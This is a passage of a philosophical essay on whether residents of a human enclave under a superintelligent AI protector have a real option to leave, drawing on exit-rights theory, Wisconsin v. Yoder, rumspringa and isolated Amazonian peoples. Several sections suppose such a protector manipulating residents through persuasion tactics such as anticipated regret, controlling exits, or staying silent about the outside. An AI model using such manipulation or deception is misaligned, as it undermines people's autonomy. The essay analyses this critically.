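A protector could permit all four exits and publicize the rule, and still almost nobody might be able to leave. The residents might have no ship or nowhere to go. An exit is a real option only for a person who knows of it, can afford it, can survive it and can take it without unreasonable loss. Most of the philosophical work on these conditions concerns strict religious and ethnic communities inside liberal states, where members have a legal right to leave but some plainly can't.

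### Having a right and being able to use it

Kukathas would let groups govern by almost any custom as long as members may leave. In *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, Fagan (2006) compares him with two other theorists of cultural diversity, Bhikhu Parekh and Will Kymlicka. All three think people need a right to leave to be safe from oppressive groups, but only Kukathas thinks this right is enough. He calls it the individual's one fundamental right.

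Fagan objects that arguments of this kind assume people are about equally able to leave. To use the right to leave, people have to think and act against the culture that formed them, and some cultures leave their members much less able to do that than others. Fagan argues that for some women the option of leaving does not exist in practice, even though the remedy "purports to leave the choice" to each member, as *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) puts it.

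Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the groups that treat women worst also make it hardest for them to leave. Girls get less schooling than their brothers and learn early that their job is to serve a family. They marry young, and their parents often choose the husband. By the time a woman has good reason to leave, she may have three children, no qualifications and little sense that her own wishes count. She has the same legal right to leave as her brother but a much smaller chance of using it.

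Many of these women do not want to leave. They want to stay and have the group treat them fairly, and help with leaving does not achieve that. Leslie Green made a related point in 1995 about "internal minorities", or minorities within a minority, such as gay members of a conservative church. He argued that leaving a religion or culture is risky and disorienting, so the fact that some people manage it does not show that the others have stayed voluntarily. Daniel Weinstock's *Beyond Exit Rights* (2005) also tried to shift the debate from departure to the position of those who remain.

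An enclave could disable its residents in the same way without any cruelty. A protector that cooks, heals, navigates and settles quarrels for everyone will probably raise adults who have never had to do these things. Unlike the husbands and elders in Okin's cases, who benefit from women's dependence, the protector might gain nothing from its residents' dependence, or even regret it, but the residents would be just as unable to leave.

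### What a person needs in order to leave

If everyone in an enclave believes that the north gate opens onto a cliff when it opens onto a road, nobody is stopping them from leaving, but we can't tell from their staying whether they want to go. Complete knowledge is too much to ask, since people cannot know in advance what it is like to become something else. A fairer standard would be that residents have facts they can understand and check, such as how many of the people who left ten years ago are still alive, and what those people say about leaving.

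A generous enclave can also leave its residents without means. If the protector supplies food, housing and medicine directly, residents need no wages and have no savings, so even someone who lives in luxury may be unable to buy a ticket out. Hutterites, a Christian group whose colonies hold all property in common, have faced this problem in court. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men expelled from a colony asked for a share of its assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused, upholding the group's religious autonomy. On the majority's view, someone who has worked for a colony for thirty years can leave it with nothing. One judge dissented, arguing that people must be free to change their religion and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away.

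Someone who leaves also needs somewhere to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives people a right to enter only their own country. In May 1939 Germany let the liner *St. Louis* sail from Hamburg with more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba admitted 28 of them, and the United States and Canada would not take the rest. The ship went back to Europe, where four countries accepted the passengers, and 254 of them later died in the Holocaust. If the protector and the civilization outside are the same power, it can supply a destination itself, and refusing people entry is then another way of keeping them in the enclave.

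For exit to be a real option, people must be able to do more than survive at the destination. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people can direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough to eat but only trivial choices, such as when to eat or which ear to scratch. He also imagined a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her so relentlessly that she can think only about staying alive. A human immigrant whom the outside civilization kept in a comfortable cubicle would be like the man in the pit. Moravec's emigrants, living among rivals that may eat them, would be closer to the woman on the island.

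Raz added that the variety of options matters more than their number, because a choice between hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice. The same is true of a hundred settlements with the same rules. According to the volume that contains Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), the right of exit depends on the group, the leaver's status within it, and the society the leaver would enter.

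### Whether a costly exit is still a free one

Kukathas replies to critics such as Okin that people can be free to leave even when they would give up a great deal by leaving. The loss may affect their decision, but they still make it themselves. This is a strong reply, because people give up more when they leave a better place. If a large enough loss made them captives, a protector could make an enclave's residents captive by planting orchards there and free them by letting the trees die.

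The size of the loss is therefore a poor test, and its source is a better one. Brian Barry took this approach in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Some losses are part of leaving itself, as when someone who quits a church can no longer take its sacraments. Others come from former friends exercising their own freedom to stop calling. Barry thought a liberal state had to tolerate both, but should act against losses that a group has no right to impose, such as losing a job that has nothing to do with religion.

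A resident who moves out of the enclave will miss the orchards, and her sister may refuse to write to her. The protector is not to blame for either. But if it cancels her legal protection and takes her house, it adds losses that it could easily have spared her. By raising such penalties, a protector could make it practically impossible to leave while still permitting it.

Even an obstacle that nobody imposed can undermine Kukathas's inference that people who are free to leave but stay go along with their rulers. Serena Olsaretti imagines Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Daisy is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying in the desert. Olsaretti also imagines Wendy, who is not free to leave her city because it has an impassable fence around it, but who stays voluntarily because she is perfectly happy there. Kukathas can call Daisy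 free, but he cannot treat her staying as a sign that she goes along with the city's rulers, since she would have stayed whoever they were.

Whether someone stays voluntarily depends on what counts as an acceptable alternative. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, uses an objective standard of well-being. If the standard were subjective, a party guest who thought champagne the only acceptable drink would be drinking it involuntarily, and a resident who could not bear to live without his chess club would be staying involuntarily. She accepts that people's beliefs can also affect whether they choose voluntarily, and argues that the moral character of an option can too. On that view, a father who could leave only by abandoning his small daughter might lack an acceptable alternative even if he would thrive outside.

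Somebody has to apply an objective standard, and the protector is badly placed to judge whether its own exits are acceptable. Residents might do better to rely on the testimony of people who have left, as long as they can speak freely and still have human needs.

### Ten people and one key

One resident's exit can also depend on what the others do. G. A. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) asks whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour when any of them could, with effort, start a small business. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door will then close for good on the other nine. Since nobody tries, nothing would stop any one of them from leaving. Each person is therefore free to leave, but they are not free to leave together.

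Cohen thought workers were in a similar position. He argued that there are more routes out of the working class than there are workers trying to escape it, so each worker is free to leave. But each has that freedom only if most of the others do not use theirs, so he called the class as a whole unfree. *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) defends half of this claim against a critic, George Brenkert.

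If an exit has limited places and fewer residents apply than there are places, any one resident who stayed could have left. All the residents could leave only if there were at least as many places as residents. Suppose an enclave has 10,000 residents and 500 places outside, and 300 people apply. With 200 places unfilled, the protector can truthfully tell any one of the remaining 9,700 that there is room for her, but not that there is room for them all.

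*Does collective unfreedom matter?* (2020) compares Cohen's room with one whose occupants can all leave, one after another. If nobody leaves either room, a theory that adds up each person's freedoms scores the two rooms roughly the same, which seems wrong. The article's solution draws on Pettit's idea of domination. Each prisoner in Cohen's room is in the power of the other nine, because any of them could end his chance of leaving. He could protect himself only by leaving first and locking them in, and control isn't worth much if it requires doing something so bad.

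This explains the difference between the rooms without supposing that groups have a freedom of their own, but it fits the enclave less well. While 200 places remain, no single neighbour can shut anyone in. The protector has power over all of them because it sets the number of places. If it could easily add places and refuses, it is confining the people it turns away, even though it would have admitted any one of them. If the shortage is real, a queue is much better than a fixed limit. With 500 places every year, all 10,000 could leave within twenty years, making the enclave more like the room whose occupants go one by one. The people at the back of the queue would still have a worse option if life outside became more dangerous each year.

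A village of 800 people with its own language cannot leave together if there are only 500 places. Each villager may go, but only by giving up a life among people who speak her language. Cohen recognized that people in his room might likewise stay because each was unwilling to go without the others. A protector that saw the key unused, or the places unfilled, could easily conclude that nobody wanted to leave.

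Whole communities have emigrated when another country was willing to take them. In 1873 the Canadian government offered Mennonites from the Russian Empire blocks of land, exemption from military service and control of their own schools. About 7,000 of them settled in Manitoba over the next few years, many in villages laid out like the ones they had left. After the province required English-language public schools, several thousand moved to Mexico and Paraguay in the 1920s. For such communities, a real option to leave includes land they can hold as a group and a host country that accepts their terms. It does not include a right to take villagers who would rather stay.

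### Permission to grow, and enough matter to do it

A person who stays in the enclave and enhances herself needs no destination, but she does need resources. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects a small allotment of matter to limit how far she could grow. He argues that AIs with mature technology could keep humans alive, healthy and comfortable using very little of their resources, so even slight concern for human welfare would be enough for them to do it. But matter is finite and the AIs can always use more, so he expects humanity to lack little except a large share of the universe.

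By a rough calculation, residents could become far more than human on even a small share of the Sun's energy. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. If ten billion people divided this equally and used it all for thinking, each would have about 17 megawatts, or about 870,000 times the 20 watts a human brain uses. But the Sun emits more than two billion times as much light as Earth receives, so a civilization that used all the Sun's light would stay far ahead of the residents. And if the enclave's population doubled every fifty years, each person's share would fall below the needs of a single brain within a thousand years.

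A ceiling this high does not make the enclave captivity. The exit test is whether people may transform themselves, and by any ordinary standard someone with 17 megawatts to think with has a real option to do so. No human or AI can have a right to become the most powerful mind, because only one can be. Nesov's limit matters more to whether residents are dominated. If the strongest AIs will always have billions of times the resources of any human, no amount of permitted enhancement will make a resident strong enough to stop the protector from revoking her exit.

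The limit also raises a question of fair shares. John Locke thought people could take unowned land where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nesov puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion, and an AI civilization that claimed nearly all of them before humans could travel would leave emigrants hardly anything unowned. A reply under the post suggests that humanity's share might be spread through the reachable universe as a portion of its computing, rather than held in one place. A person's allotment would then be the same everywhere, so moving away would not change it. The protector would have to give up resources, not just grant permission, to make growth a real option for people who want a great deal of it.

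### Steering people to stay or to go

A protector with a good model of human minds could change what residents want while leaving every exit open. Moravec expected something like this from his robot companies. To compete for customers, they would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as an ordinary result of commerce, not a plot to keep people on Earth. But an emigrant stops being a customer, so the companies would have a reason to make staying seem attractive.

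Raz treated manipulation as a separate threat to a person's independence because, unlike coercion, it corrupts how people choose between their options without changing the options themselves. That makes it hard to detect with the exit test, which covers only the options.

AI systems are already good persuaders. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), participants held written conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI outperformed ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. It also outperformed 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

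To learn how the AI obtained donations, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven possible mechanisms. These included anticipated regret and identity labelling, which means encouraging people to see themselves as the kind of person who would do what the persuader wants. A protector could use both on a woman who wants to leave. Without saying anything false, it might ask her to picture her father's funeral taking place without her, or remark that she had always held the family together.

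These results do not show that an AI could talk someone into giving up their home or their body. Changing an opinion after a written chat requires no sacrifice, and giving to charity is a small decision compared with emigrating. A resident considering uploading could take years to decide and hear from friends on both sides, and she might have convictions that no conversation would change. The experiments also used few canvassers, who could not use their voices or faces in writing. But the experiments may also understate what a protector could do. It would be far more capable than any system of 2026, and could have known a resident since birth and spoken to her every day. Short conversations with strangers cannot show whether such influence builds up over decades or wears off.

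The protector could not obey a ban on all influence, because it decides what the gate looks like and how long the paperwork takes, and these details affect how many people leave even if it doesn't intend them to. A more workable rule would forbid the protector to choose such details for their effect on how many people leave, and would require it to publish its reasons. Residents could also consult an independent AI system that argued the other side. That would help if the two systems drew attention to different facts, but if both were superhuman persuaders, people might end up agreeing with whichever they had heard last.

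People can also be steered outward. A protector that wanted its territory back could make residents restless until they chose to leave, and it would easily pass the exit test. Moravec's plan for one copy to stay and another to emigrate involves both kinds of steering, because he called the emigrating copy an "emboldened" edition. The original person decided on the plan, but perhaps neither of the two people who live with the result would have made the same choice without the changes to their minds. An unmanipulated choice is the hardest condition of a real option for residents to check, because if a protector had shaped their wishes well, those wishes would feel like their own.

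### The right to come back

A right of return is permission to come back to the enclave after leaving it, and it can decide whether leaving is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that a resident will like life outside, G what she gains if she does, and B what she loses if she doesn't and has to stay there. Her expected gain from leaving is then:

pG − (1 − p)B

If she can come home after a disappointment, her loss is only that of the failed attempt, r, instead of B. Suppose p is 0.4, G is 10, B is 20 and r is 3. Without a right of return, leaving has an expected value of −8, so she stays. A right of return raises the expected value of the same journey to the same destination to 2.2, so she goes.

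A protector that wanted to keep people in could therefore let them leave but not return. Cuba's rules once had some of this effect. Until January 2013, Cubans needed a permit to travel abroad, and those who stayed away for more than eleven months generally lost the right to live in Cuba. The government then abolished the permit and extended the limit on absences to two years. The Universal Declaration puts the right to return to one's own country in the same sentence as the right to leave.

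People can have a real option to leave without being able to return. Most Irish emigrants to America in the nineteenth century never went home, but letters from relatives had told them roughly what to expect. Being able to return matters most when people cannot learn enough beforehand, as is usually the case with enhancement or joining a civilization of much faster minds. Returnees also help those who stay, who can hear what they found and judge for themselves how much they have changed.

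Some exits cannot be reversed. A woman who uploads through a destructive scan might visit the enclave in a robot body, if she survived at all, but nobody could give her back the life she had. The best a protector can offer her is a long delay before the scan and an honest account of the dispute over whether a person survives uploading. A protector may also have good reason to refuse entry to people who return with dangerous powers, or to admit them only if they give those powers up. That reason does not apply to someone who returns much as she left, and shutting her out would punish her for leaving.

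### Moravec's and Yudkowsky's terms

Moravec's proposal gives a leaver adequate means to go, since her severance payment covers a comfortable homestead in space and she needs nobody's agreement to settle there. Taking away her legal protection, income and vote is much harder to defend, because human voters could let her keep them, at least until she became dangerous. She also may not live on Earth again, even if space disappoints her.

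The longer she waits to leave, the less likely she is to survive. Moravec thought a few latecomers might escape the established Exes and reach open space. Others might negotiate favourable terms for being absorbed by a larger being, and he compared them both to students meeting company recruiters and to Faust taking bids for his soul. Someone leaving Earth in 2200 might have to choose between being absorbed and fleeing to the stars. A homestead would no longer be safe, so the payment would have to grow with the danger to keep the escape clause a real option.

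*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* does better on means and destination. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligent AI would not care "how many green pieces of paper you own", and that everyone alive at the time could have an equal share of the Solar System. By mass, each share is about a third of the dwarf planet Ceres. The offer also avoids the problem in Cohen's room, because all six billion people could accept on the same day and each would still get a share. But the only way out is to upload, so someone who thinks uploading is death has no acceptable exit. Yudkowsky mentions no share for people who want to leave in their own bodies.

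Later generations might not receive the same offer. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the available matter once, among those alive at the start, and then requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen at least a "Minimum Living Space". This minimum could be lavish, perhaps enough computing power to run a transhuman mind until the end of the universe. But a girl born on Old Earth might have parents who turned down uploading, and their shares with it, and so have no such space to give her. Yudkowsky did not specify whether a share would be reserved for her. If none were, she could be permitted to leave, as her parents were, but lack the means to do so.

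## Children, and people who do not know there is an outside

The founders of an enclave may know exactly what they are giving up, but their grandchildren will be born there without having chosen it. By the time those grandchildren are old enough to leave, their upbringing will have strongly influenced whether they want to and whether they could cope outside. A protector could allow every adult to leave and still keep nearly all of them because of how the enclave raises its children.

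### The right to an open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this worry its best-known form in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a spouse, are no use to a small child, but adults can ruin them before the child is old enough to use them. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, defines as rights that children cannot yet exercise but will be able to exercise at maturity. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cuts off the legs of a baby who cannot walk yet violates a right to walk that the baby would have used later. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg compared the adult in charge to a trustee, who guards the child's rights partly against the parents and partly against the child.

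The adults in an enclave hold a child's right to leave in trust until she is old enough to use it. A girl of six cannot emigrate alone, and whoever finds her at the gate should take her home. But if the adults raise her so that she still cannot leave at twenty, they have taken away the right they were holding for her.

Feinberg wanted children to enter adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible. Taken literally, this is impossible. A child is awake for about 70,000 hours between the ages of four and eighteen. If it takes 10,000 hours to become a concert violinist, a gymnast or a Talmudic scholar, a child has time to prepare for at most seven such futures, even if they do nothing else. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly objected that sampling everything closes off futures that require an early start and deep commitment. A boy who spends a month in each of ten churches does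 not learn what it is like to belong to one. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for Feinberg's ideal, and *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* describes considerable dispute about what counts as a threat to the right.

Feinberg saw that parents cannot simply ask what the future adult would want, because how they raise her helps to decide who she becomes. He answered that parents should follow the child's own tendencies as these appear. This is sensible advice when a child keeps taking clocks apart, but it is less help in an enclave, because young children show no early aptitude for living as an upload.

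A more modest aim is to keep a few very important futures open. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes an education that gives students a reasonable ability to leave their community if membership becomes too painful, without trying to make them choose all their beliefs rationally. An enclave could meet that standard and still raise its children in a particular way of life.

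Enhancement raises a problem of timing that emigration does not. A child born deaf usually learns spoken language much better if surgeons fit a cochlear implant in the first few years of life, so parents who wait for the child's consent have in effect made the choice themselves. If some enhancement worked only on a developing brain, refusing it would rule out an enhanced life for the child, while accepting it might rule out an ordinary human one. When a change works equally well at any age, it is better to wait, because an unenhanced adult can still choose either life.

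### Amish children and high school

American judges faced a version of this problem with the Old Order Amish, a Christian group who live mainly by farming, do without cars and television, and believe that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Two Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, and Adin Yutzy, a member of a related Mennonite church, stopped sending their children after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. A county court fined each father five dollars.

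The Amish accepted the first eight grades because children needed to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success and took adolescents away when they should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States.

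In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of religion prevents a state from forcing Amish parents to send their children to formal high school until sixteen. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared. Chief Justice Warren Burger found this speculative, since nobody had shown that leavers became a burden on society, and he thought employers would welcome their self-reliance and dedication to work. Wisconsin's argument also implied that the parents might be preventing their children from making an intelligent choice between Amish life and life outside. Burger answered that a state which could "save" a child by requiring two more years of school would itself largely determine the child's religious future.

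Burger was right that two years of high school are not neutral, but neither are two years on the family farm. He preferred the farm because of the parents' rights, which he said did not depend on the children's religious interests.

Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought the case was close. He noted that some Amish children might want to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. He joined the majority partly because eight years of school had already given the children basic literacy, and Wisconsin had not shown that they could not learn academic skills later. He would have considered it a very different case if the parents had refused all schooling.

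Justice William Douglas dissented in part because two of the children, Barbara and Vernon, had not testified about their own views. He wanted new hearings to find out what they thought. He agreed with the majority about Frieda's father, since Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school. Douglas wrote that the decision put the children's future at risk, not the parents', and that a child kept out of high school would be "forever barred" from the diverse modern world. He added that asking every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin would not be hard, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256. Burger replied that the children were not parties to the case and that the state had never accused the parents of overruling them.

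The hearing Justice Douglas wanted would protect a girl who already longs to go to high school, but it would do much less for one whose upbringing has left her without that wish. Frieda was answering questions in her own father's prosecution, and her last two answers, which another justice thought summed up her testimony, were both just "yes". Under Feinberg's principle, a hearing is not enough, because adults must preserve a child's later choices even if the child would give them up at fifteen.

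Burger's reasoning also applies poorly to an enclave because it depended on an outside world that would hire a hard-working farm boy, and a civilization of much faster minds would not. The gap between an enclave school and life outside would be far wider than two years of lessons. But an outside civilization that could teach an adult in a month what human schools teach in ten years might make up for a narrow childhood in a way that Wisconsin could not. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that liberal states should in any case aim their policies at adults, by protecting basic rights of exit and adding paths into the wider society. A protector could provide excellent paths, but people would need to know about them to use them.

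### Whether rumspringa is a real choice

The Amish answer the charge that they decide for their children by baptizing only people old enough to choose. *Consenting Adults* (Mazie, 2005) describes rumspringa ("running around"), in which the community releases young people from church rules at sixteen and gives them a year or more to try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock and roll before they decide whether to be baptized. Their consent has to be explicit, so it avoids Hume's objection to inferring consent from the mere fact of staying. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no vow and, in most Amish communities, will not be shunned.

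Rumspringa is usually tamer than its popular image. In Busted Halo's *Almost Amish*, Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, says that most young people stay within accepted Amish behaviour. Amish America's *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)* adds that most still live at home. According to Elizabethtown College, a typical evening is a "singing", where a group meets in someone's house, sings hymns for several hours, and then eats and talks. Rumspringa gives these teenagers more independence from their parents but only a limited look at any other life.

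Even Amish teenagers who rebel see an unrepresentative part of the outside world. A seventeen-year-old can buy a car and go to a nightclub, but a year of parties does not show him what it is like to be a chemist, and he left school at fourteen. Everyone he loves is Amish. The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return* reports the view that the culture is "stacked" in favour of staying and that leaving is a little like going to a foreign country. When a young person from the very conservative Swartzentruber group moves out, the family keeps setting a place for them at every meal.

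A family does nothing wrong by keeping a chair for an absent son, and leaving any loving home will sadden the people who stay. Econlib (2010) argues that an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy knows what she is getting into, so her consent is meaningful despite her upbringing. That seems right about marriage, since she has watched Amish marriages all her life, but she knows much less about what she is turning down. The post ends with the question of whether it would matter if 90 per cent of people were Amish. It matters a great deal for an enclave, because someone who leaves the Amish today joins hundreds of millions of other people, while someone who leaves the last human territory may find no human society at all.

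Mazie concludes that people who would leave groups alone underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while people who want the state to secure that right underestimate how much intervention this would take. He therefore rejects exit as the test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority. The exit test for enclaves faces the same difficulty as soon as the founders have children.

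An enclave could offer a better rumspringa than the Amish do, with a year outside at the protector's expense and a guaranteed right of return. But an unenhanced eighteen-year-old would not understand much of what she saw there. She would need enhancement to understand it, and the enhancement would have to be reversible for the year to count as a trial. If she reversed it and came home, she might remember having understood something wonderful but no longer be able to understand it.

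### A class about the outside

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, tries to combine strict communities with a guarantee for their children. In its story, a wizard reveals a new archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group of like-minded people who want to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and people who want to lose weight each set up communities under their own charters. A central authority, UniGov, stops the communities from invading or polluting one another. It also lets each community decide how much information it receives from the rest, so nobody may broadcast television to people who have chosen to live without it.

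Alexander then imagines an atheist lesbian daughter born to founders of the Christian colony. She can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov will destroy the city if anyone uses the slightest coercion to keep her. He thinks this is "not nearly enough", because a child may not know that escape is possible, or may believe that wanting it is wicked. So UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representative teaches every child a compulsory class. The children get a basic "non-brainwashed" view of the world and learn where to find the nearest official who can take their request to leave. They also learn about the other communities, including UniGov's capital, which admits anyone, and are reminded that a large enough group can have a galleon of its own.

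The class overrides the community's control over information, so parents in the Archipelago must let the teacher in even if they keep out films and newspapers.

Some of the syllabus would carry over easily to an enclave. Children would need to learn that there is an outside, that they may go there when they grow up, and where to ask about it. They should also learn how many people have left, what happened to them, and that philosophers disagree about whether uploading kills a person. An honest course would also cover the protector, including its power to close the gate. The end of Alexander's list would be worth copying too. If a few hundred people could get the means to found another human settlement, many who dreaded joining the machines might still have somewhere they wanted to go.

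The difficulty is the "non-brainwashed" view of the world. Alexander can leave it vague because his readers live in the wider world and know roughly what the islanders are missing, but nobody in an enclave would have that knowledge. If the protector writes the course, it controls both the exit and everything children believe about it. An AI that can out-argue professional canvassers could probably fill or empty the enclave with one well-made lesson. Human teachers would be less persuasive and would share their pupils' interests, but they would know only what the protector had told them.

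People who had left and come back could teach about the outside from experience. But their accounts would be biased, since those who were happiest outside would mostly have stayed there. Letters and visits from emigrants would correct some of that bias. A sensible arrangement would let residents hire the teachers, let emigrants and returnees speak to classes without the protector's approval, and let older pupils go outside to check a few of the claims. Even then, this teaching would work only if humans could partly understand the outside.

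A weekly class of this kind is a much smaller demand on a community than the one Wisconsin made of the Amish. It tells children that there is an outside and where to go if they want to leave, but postpones teaching the skills they would need there. That may be enough if adults can get those skills whenever they ask for them. Otherwise, most of the children would learn that they can leave but never have the skills to live outside.

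### Truman's town

In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has lived since birth on an enormous covered set, unaware that he is the star of a television programme. His wife, parents and friends are actors. When he tells his teacher that he wants to be an explorer, she tells him there is nothing left to explore. The producers stage his father's drowning to make him afraid of the sea that surrounds the town, and a travel agency displays a poster of an airliner struck by lightning. Truman has heard of other countries, but he doesn't know about the world outside the studio wall, which is the only other place he could actually go.

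In *The Truman Show*, the show's creator, Christof, defends himself with a version of the exit test. When a caller describes Truman as a prisoner, Christof replies that Truman could leave at any time, and that nobody could prevent him if he were absolutely determined to discover the truth. This turns out to be half true. Near the end, Christof tries to stop Truman with an artificial storm that nearly drowns him, but Truman sails on to the wall of the set, finds a door and walks out.

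Suppose instead that Truman had never grown suspicious and had died in the town at eighty, without anyone ever turning him back at a door. The exit test should still class him as a captive, because the crew would have kept him there by lying to him. Locke's man in the locked room wrongly thinks he can leave, whereas Truman is more like a prisoner whose warder has unlocked the cell and told him it is bolted.

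Schwitzgebel (2023), in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, reaches a similar verdict about humans confining an AI. He argues that if a superintelligent AI were a moral person, testing it in a simulated world that it took for the real one would be massive deception and the imprisonment of an innocent. He allows that very large risks might justify this, as a pandemic can justify quarantine, but only if government agencies do it under an unbiased court. The commenter chinaphil objected that parents "box" their children all the time, because children are not yet ready for the real world. Parents do this, and most also lie to their children a little about it, but they mean the child to find out and grow up, while Christof's plan required that Truman never find out.

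A protector could end up with a town like Truman's without lying. The founders die, the old records become hard to read, and after 400 years nobody remembers that there is anything beyond the mountains. The protector never mentions it. Silence is usually a lesser wrong than deception, and a stranger may have no duty to tell people about every opportunity they are missing. But this protector is like a warder who unlocks a cell without telling the prisoner, because it controls the only exit, knows that the residents have forgotten it, and could tell them with almost no effort.

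The founders might have asked for that silence so that their descendants would live in peace, but their request does little to justify it. They could give up their own knowledge of the outside, but they held their descendants' right to leave only in trust.

### Peoples who live in isolation

A few governments have to decide whether to approach people who have little or no contact with outsiders. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* estimates that South America has around 50 such societies. Brazil sent missions to contact such peoples for decades, and disease followed. The Panará numbered several hundred when a government expedition reached them in 1973, and two years later 79 were alive. According to Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy*, experiences like this led FUNAI, the Brazilian agency for Indigenous affairs, to stop forcing contact in the late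 1980s and protect the peoples' land instead.

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) argued that leaving tribes alone does not keep them isolated, because loggers, miners and drug traffickers reach them anyway and bring infections when there is no doctor to treat them. "People are going extinct while the world watches," Walker told VICE News. He and Hill wanted governments to make planned contact instead, with food and round-the-clock medical care.

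Survival International (2015), which campaigns for tribal peoples, called the editorial "dangerous and misleading". It said the contacts Walker and Hill cited as examples had been catastrophes that left many people dead. The following year, FUNAI published an open letter from 18 experts who also rejected controlled contact, as Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

The figures on deaths partly support each side. In another 2015 paper, Walker, Hill and Lisa Sattenspiel counted 117 epidemics among 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. Death rates were lower in later decades and in societies that had been in peaceful contact for longer. So contact has become less deadly, but the first years are still the worst, and a medical team would have to stay in remote forest for a long time to make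 contact safe.

Brazil has kept the no-contact rule, except in emergencies or when a group seeks contact itself. In 2019 a FUNAI expedition with medical staff sought out a group of Korubo because officials feared fighting between them and their neighbours, the Matis. In November 2022 Supreme Court justice Edson Fachin ordered the federal government to protect the land of isolated peoples. In February 2025 a young man from an isolated group walked into a riverside village in the state of Amazonas, apparently looking for fire, and went back into the forest within a day.

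That visit also shows that isolated people often know something about the outside. In an article carried by Amazon Watch, the journalist David Hill points out that "uncontacted" is sometimes the wrong word for them. Ancestors of the Mashco Piro in Peru fled the killings of the rubber boom in the 1890s, and their descendants seem to avoid strangers less out of ignorance than because of a decision based on information more than a century old.

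Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* reports Walker and Hill's argument that isolated people would eagerly accept contact if they had "full information" and knew that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. This may be true of many, but the only way to inform them is to contact them, which exposes them to the risk before they can decide whether to take it.

Most of the dispute over contacting isolated peoples in the Amazon rests on facts that would differ in an enclave. Walker and Hill's case for acting now depends on intruders that Brazil cannot keep out, but a superintelligent protector could presumably guard a border completely. Survival's case depends on infections that such a protector could prevent. Without these two dangers, the remaining question is whether to tell contented people about a world they have never heard of.

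### Telling them

Residents cannot use their right to leave if they do not know there is anywhere to go and their protector does not tell them. But if it tells them, it may destroy the way of life it was protecting, since some ways of life depend on their members believing that there is no other.

The second half of this dilemma is easy to overstate. The Amish see cars every day, and their parents accept eight years of schooling partly so that children can deal with outsiders. Hostetler thought compulsory high school would destroy them, but that would immerse their adolescents in another way of life for a year or two, which is much more than knowing that it exists. Communities with a strong sense of why they live as they do can probably survive knowing about alternatives. The ones at risk are those whose religion or politics would make no sense if there were an outside, such as a people who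 believe that their valley is the whole world and that their ancestors keep it lit.

A protector cannot ask people whether they want to know about an outside world without revealing that it exists. It could instead tell them only that there is more to learn about the world, and whom to ask, so that those who preferred not to know could leave it there. Adults with a parent who had Huntington's disease have a similar choice. They know that a genetic test could show whether they will develop it too, and most choose not to take it. The plan's weakness is that a single curious teenager who asked about the mountains could tell the whole valley the same day, including people who had chosen not to know, whereas a genetic test result concerns only one family.

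If telling people about the outside would kill them, as it still might in the Amazon, a protector has good reason to wait until it is safe. The case for silence is much weaker if telling them would only change what they believe. The adults of the valley would lose something precious without having agreed to. But children are born there every year, and a protector that stays silent decides for each of them that they will never have a choice.

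Brazil's rule does not force that choice on anyone, because it lets isolated people initiate contact. They can do so because they have seen aircraft and found steel tools, and know that there are people outside. A protector that waited for its residents to ask would need to leave them at least that much evidence of the outside.

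## Whether free departure empties an enclave

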